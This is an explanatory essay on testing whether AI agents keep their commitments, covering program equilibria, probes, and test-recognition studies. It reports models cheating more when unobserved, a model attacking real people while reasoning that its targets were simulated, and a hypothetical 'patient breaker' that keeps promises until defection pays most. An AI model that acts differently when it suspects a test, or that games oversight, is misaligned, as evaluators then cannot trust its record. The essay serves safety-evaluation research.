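Further training is the only one of the four causes that changes the model's weights. A long record or a cheating teammate changes what the agent reads, and the effect should disappear when that text does. Vaid tested this by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. When the second problem came in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh copy of the model took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the difference had disappeared.

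An agent that starts breaking commitments after training may have had the same disposition all along, such as following a rule only while others seem to follow it. In that case, its developer mistook the disposition for a firmer one. Experimenters can test for this by showing an agent that other promisers have broken their word while its own partner has behaved perfectly. If the agent then breaks its promise, the partner's conduct doesn't excuse it, so the agent never had a commitment that held regardless of what others do.

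Reasoning is harder to classify because it changes which facts and consequences the agent considers before acting, but not the weights or the facts themselves. If an agent keeps its promise when it answers quickly but breaks it after thinking, it was disposed to keep promises only when it didn't calculate the consequences.

A developer can undo the effect of a bad record by starting a new conversation, but that would also erase the promises the agent made in the old one. It would be safer to carry over a separate list of outstanding commitments without the history of grievances. A new conversation doesn't repair damage to the weights, so developers need to repeat their tests of promise-keeping after every update.

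The distinction may not last if developers train later models on records of their agents' behavior. Cheating that began as a response to one teammate could then be trained into the next model's weights. Vaid leaves open whether this would produce lasting misalignment.

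## Can others tell that an agent will keep its word?

A disposition to keep promises benefits an agent only if others can recognise it, and people are rather poor at recognising it even when they can see someone blush or hear their tone of voice. A software agent has no face, but others might be able to inspect the program that will decide whether it keeps its word.

### Programs that read each other

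In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move, and each program reads the other's code before acting. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes his central idea, the program equilibrium, which is a pair of programs such that neither player could earn more by submitting a different one.

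In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, because the opponent's program then defects. Neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, even though they play only once and nobody enforces anything. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

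In the trust game, only the promiser's program has to be readable. If the code does the work whenever the truster relies on it, the truster can see this and rely on it, and both get 10. A promiser who rewrote the code to take the 14 would get 5, because the truster would see the change and stay out. The code binds the promiser, so this research concerns cooperation, not whether an agent keeps a promise it is free to break.

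Cooperation is fragile when programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the first program plays.

### Cooperation through proof or similarity

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced comparing code with searching for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

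Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If a proof of P exists, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes P true. So anyone who reads the code can prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. A proof of P therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

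Real programs can't search for proofs forever. According to Duclaux and colleagues, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) showed that a program that looks only for proofs up to a fixed length still cooperates with a copy of itself if the limit is high enough.

Duclaux and colleagues then proved that this cautious program defects against a trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. Nobody can exploit the cautious program, so it must be the one that defects, and the trusting program loses. An agent that relies on others unless it can prove they will break their word risks the same result.

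In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022), the programs need much less information. Each sees a single number that measures how different the two programs are, and can cooperate if that number is below some threshold.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) models how similar two players need to be for cooperation to be the better choice. Suppose that if one player changes its move, the other makes the same change with probability *b*. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting then gets 1 with probability *b* and 5 otherwise, or 5 − 4*b* on average. Cooperating gives 3, so it is better when *b* is above one half. This reasoning is controversial because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. It also helps less in the trust game, where the truster has already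 acted when the promiser chooses. The truster learns only that the promiser resembles it, which is reassuring if the truster keeps its own word.

Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models a similarity score before a single prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, while GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that supposedly came from coin tosses or die rolls. Unless the models learn to check where a score comes from, any agent that intends to break its word could win their cooperation by claiming a high score.

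### From readable code to unreadable weights

Language models can read strategic programs fairly well. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 88% correctly when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. If a truster in the trust game misjudged 12% of keepers and 12% of breakers, keepers would average 9.4 and breakers about 6.1.

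However, nobody had written those strategies to fool a reader. In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played each other, and revised them after reading the opponent's previous code. Copies told to deceive sometimes wrote programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead, but they didn't earn substantially more than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated selection among the agents, cooperative and deceptive populations could each be stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over.

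A language model's decisions come from billions of weights rather than a short program like these, and nobody can yet read from the weights whether the model will take the 14. A truster with access to both sets of weights could check that they are identical, but Kundu and colleagues note that exact copies would also need the same instructions and surrounding software. For example, one copy might have orders to get the best price at any cost.

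A model could instead write a short program to act on its behalf. The other party could then trust the program as it would an automatically enforced contract, but would learn nothing about what the model does when no program binds it.

Trusters will usually have only partial information about an agent. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. They give the example of testing an agent from the outside. An agent that behaves well on every test case can still behave differently in other cases, so tests deter cheating only if the agent can't distinguish them from real use.

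### Records, written reasoning and internal states

A behavioural record is the easiest evidence to collect. Suppose a truster thinks an agent is equally likely to be a keeper, which always keeps its promises, or a breaker, which keeps them only in tests it recognises. If breakers recognise half of all tests, five kept promises in a row raise the probability that the agent is a keeper to 97%. If they recognise 95%, five kept promises raise it only to 56%, and the truster needs 58 to reach 95%. If they recognise every test, the probability stays at 50% however long the record is. The calculation also assumes that recognising one test is independent of recognising another, which is optimistic if all the tests share the same giveaway.

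A model's written reasoning can reveal that it plans to break a commitment, as the private plans in Shi and colleagues' repeated games often did. A harmless-looking plan is weaker evidence that the model will keep its word. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. An agent might similarly say that breaking a promise would be wrong and then break it, or convince itself that the promise was only part of an exercise.

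Measurements of a model's internal activity come closest to a human blush, because that activity produces the model's behaviour. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a pattern in this activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes distinguished test prompts from prompts in real use better than chance in all six models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity. After the adjustment, the model behaved during a test as it did with real users.

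A probe that predicts broken promises would need examples of a model's internal activity before it kept promises and before it broke them, and would have to work on kinds of promise not included in those examples. It also requires access to the model's internals, so most parties relying on the agent would have to trust what the developer or an auditor told them.

### How suspicion of a test affects behaviour

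Models are good at recognising tests, and newer ones seem to be better. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models in the study. Because the models were asked directly, these results don't show whether they wonder about it unprompted.

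In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

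A model that considers whether it is being tested won't necessarily act differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a forum writer called cheema discusses Anthropic's own audits, in which measurements of internal states linked awareness of a test to a particular choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. Cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

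In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another forum writer, peralice (2026), tested the effect directly by adding one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If promise-breaking followed the same pattern, a tester who disclosed the test would see Fable 5.2 break 7% of its promises, while users would see it break 34%. The experiment covered only one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

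In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.

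A test can make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on the model and on what it infers the tester wants. When a scenario is conspicuously built around a promise and a bribe, its purpose is nearly obvious, so an agent that keeps its word there may only have recognised the expected answer.

### Catching an agent that is waiting for a better moment

A patient breaker is hard to catch because it has good reason to keep most of its promises. Suppose an agent makes five promises to the same truster, one per round. It earns 10 for each promise it keeps. Breaking a promise earns it an extra 4 in the first round, 8 in the second, then 16, 32 and 64. After a breach, the truster refuses to deal with the agent, which then earns 5 in each remaining round. Keeping every promise earns 50 and breaking the first earns 34, but keeping four and breaking the last earns 114. The patient breaker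 therefore has a perfect record until the final round. If it expects an even larger temptation later, it may keep the fifth promise too.

A test for such an agent could use ordinary commercial work. For example, the agent might sell printing to small firms, and a buyer might have to cancel an order with another supplier before the agent delivers. The agent would write its own messages, so that any promise is its own, and would learn that the buyer had cancelled before choosing whether to do the job. Ideally the buyers would be real people who had agreed to take part, with real money at stake and compensation for any losses, so that an agent that believed the deal was real would be right.

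The experimenter would record how often the agent declines to promise, and run some deals in which it can't make promises. Without those deals for comparison, a generous agent would look like one that keeps its word. In other deals, the experimenter would randomly switch the agent to a new buyer who had received the same promise from another seller, as in Vanberg's experiment.

The gain from breaking a promise would rise far beyond any in the agent's training, while the gain from keeping it stayed the same. Some relationships would end on a date the agent knew in advance. In some deals, the buyer would see only whether the prints arrived, and deliveries would sometimes fail by chance, so the agent would have reason to think nobody could identify a breach.

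To measure how suspicion of being tested affects the agents, the experimenter could tell half of them that the environment measures behaviour, as peralice did. Separate copies of the model could also rate how much each transcript looks like a test, using Li and colleagues' method. If the agent keeps fewer promises in the deals that look most real, its overall score overstates how reliably it keeps its word. The experimenter would then repeat the whole experiment with new scenarios after the developer had trained the model on something unrelated.

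Existing experiments include most of these parts, but separately.

| Part of the test | A close existing experiment | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes its own promise | Shi and colleagues' repeated games | Announcements, not explicit promises |
| The truster relies on the agent first | *CoopEval*'s trust game | No promises |
| The stakes rise | Woike and Kanngiesser's repayment study | People only, with at most a dollar to gain |
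| The agent knows which round is last | De Melo and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma | No promises |
| The truster can't identify a breach | Charness and Dufwenberg's die roll | People only |
| The test follows unrelated training | *CoopShift*'s seven training stages | No promises, and one model family |

Even if an agent kept all of 300 promises in the full test, it could still break about 1% of promises in similar situations, which would matter to a company whose agents make millions of them. The test also can't rule out that an agent is waiting to break its word for a larger gain than any tester can offer.

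An imperfect test could still give agents that keep their word an advantage if testers published the results for each version of a model, because others could then refuse to deal with any version that failed. But the larger the gain from breaking a promise, the more promise-breakers the test would have to catch.
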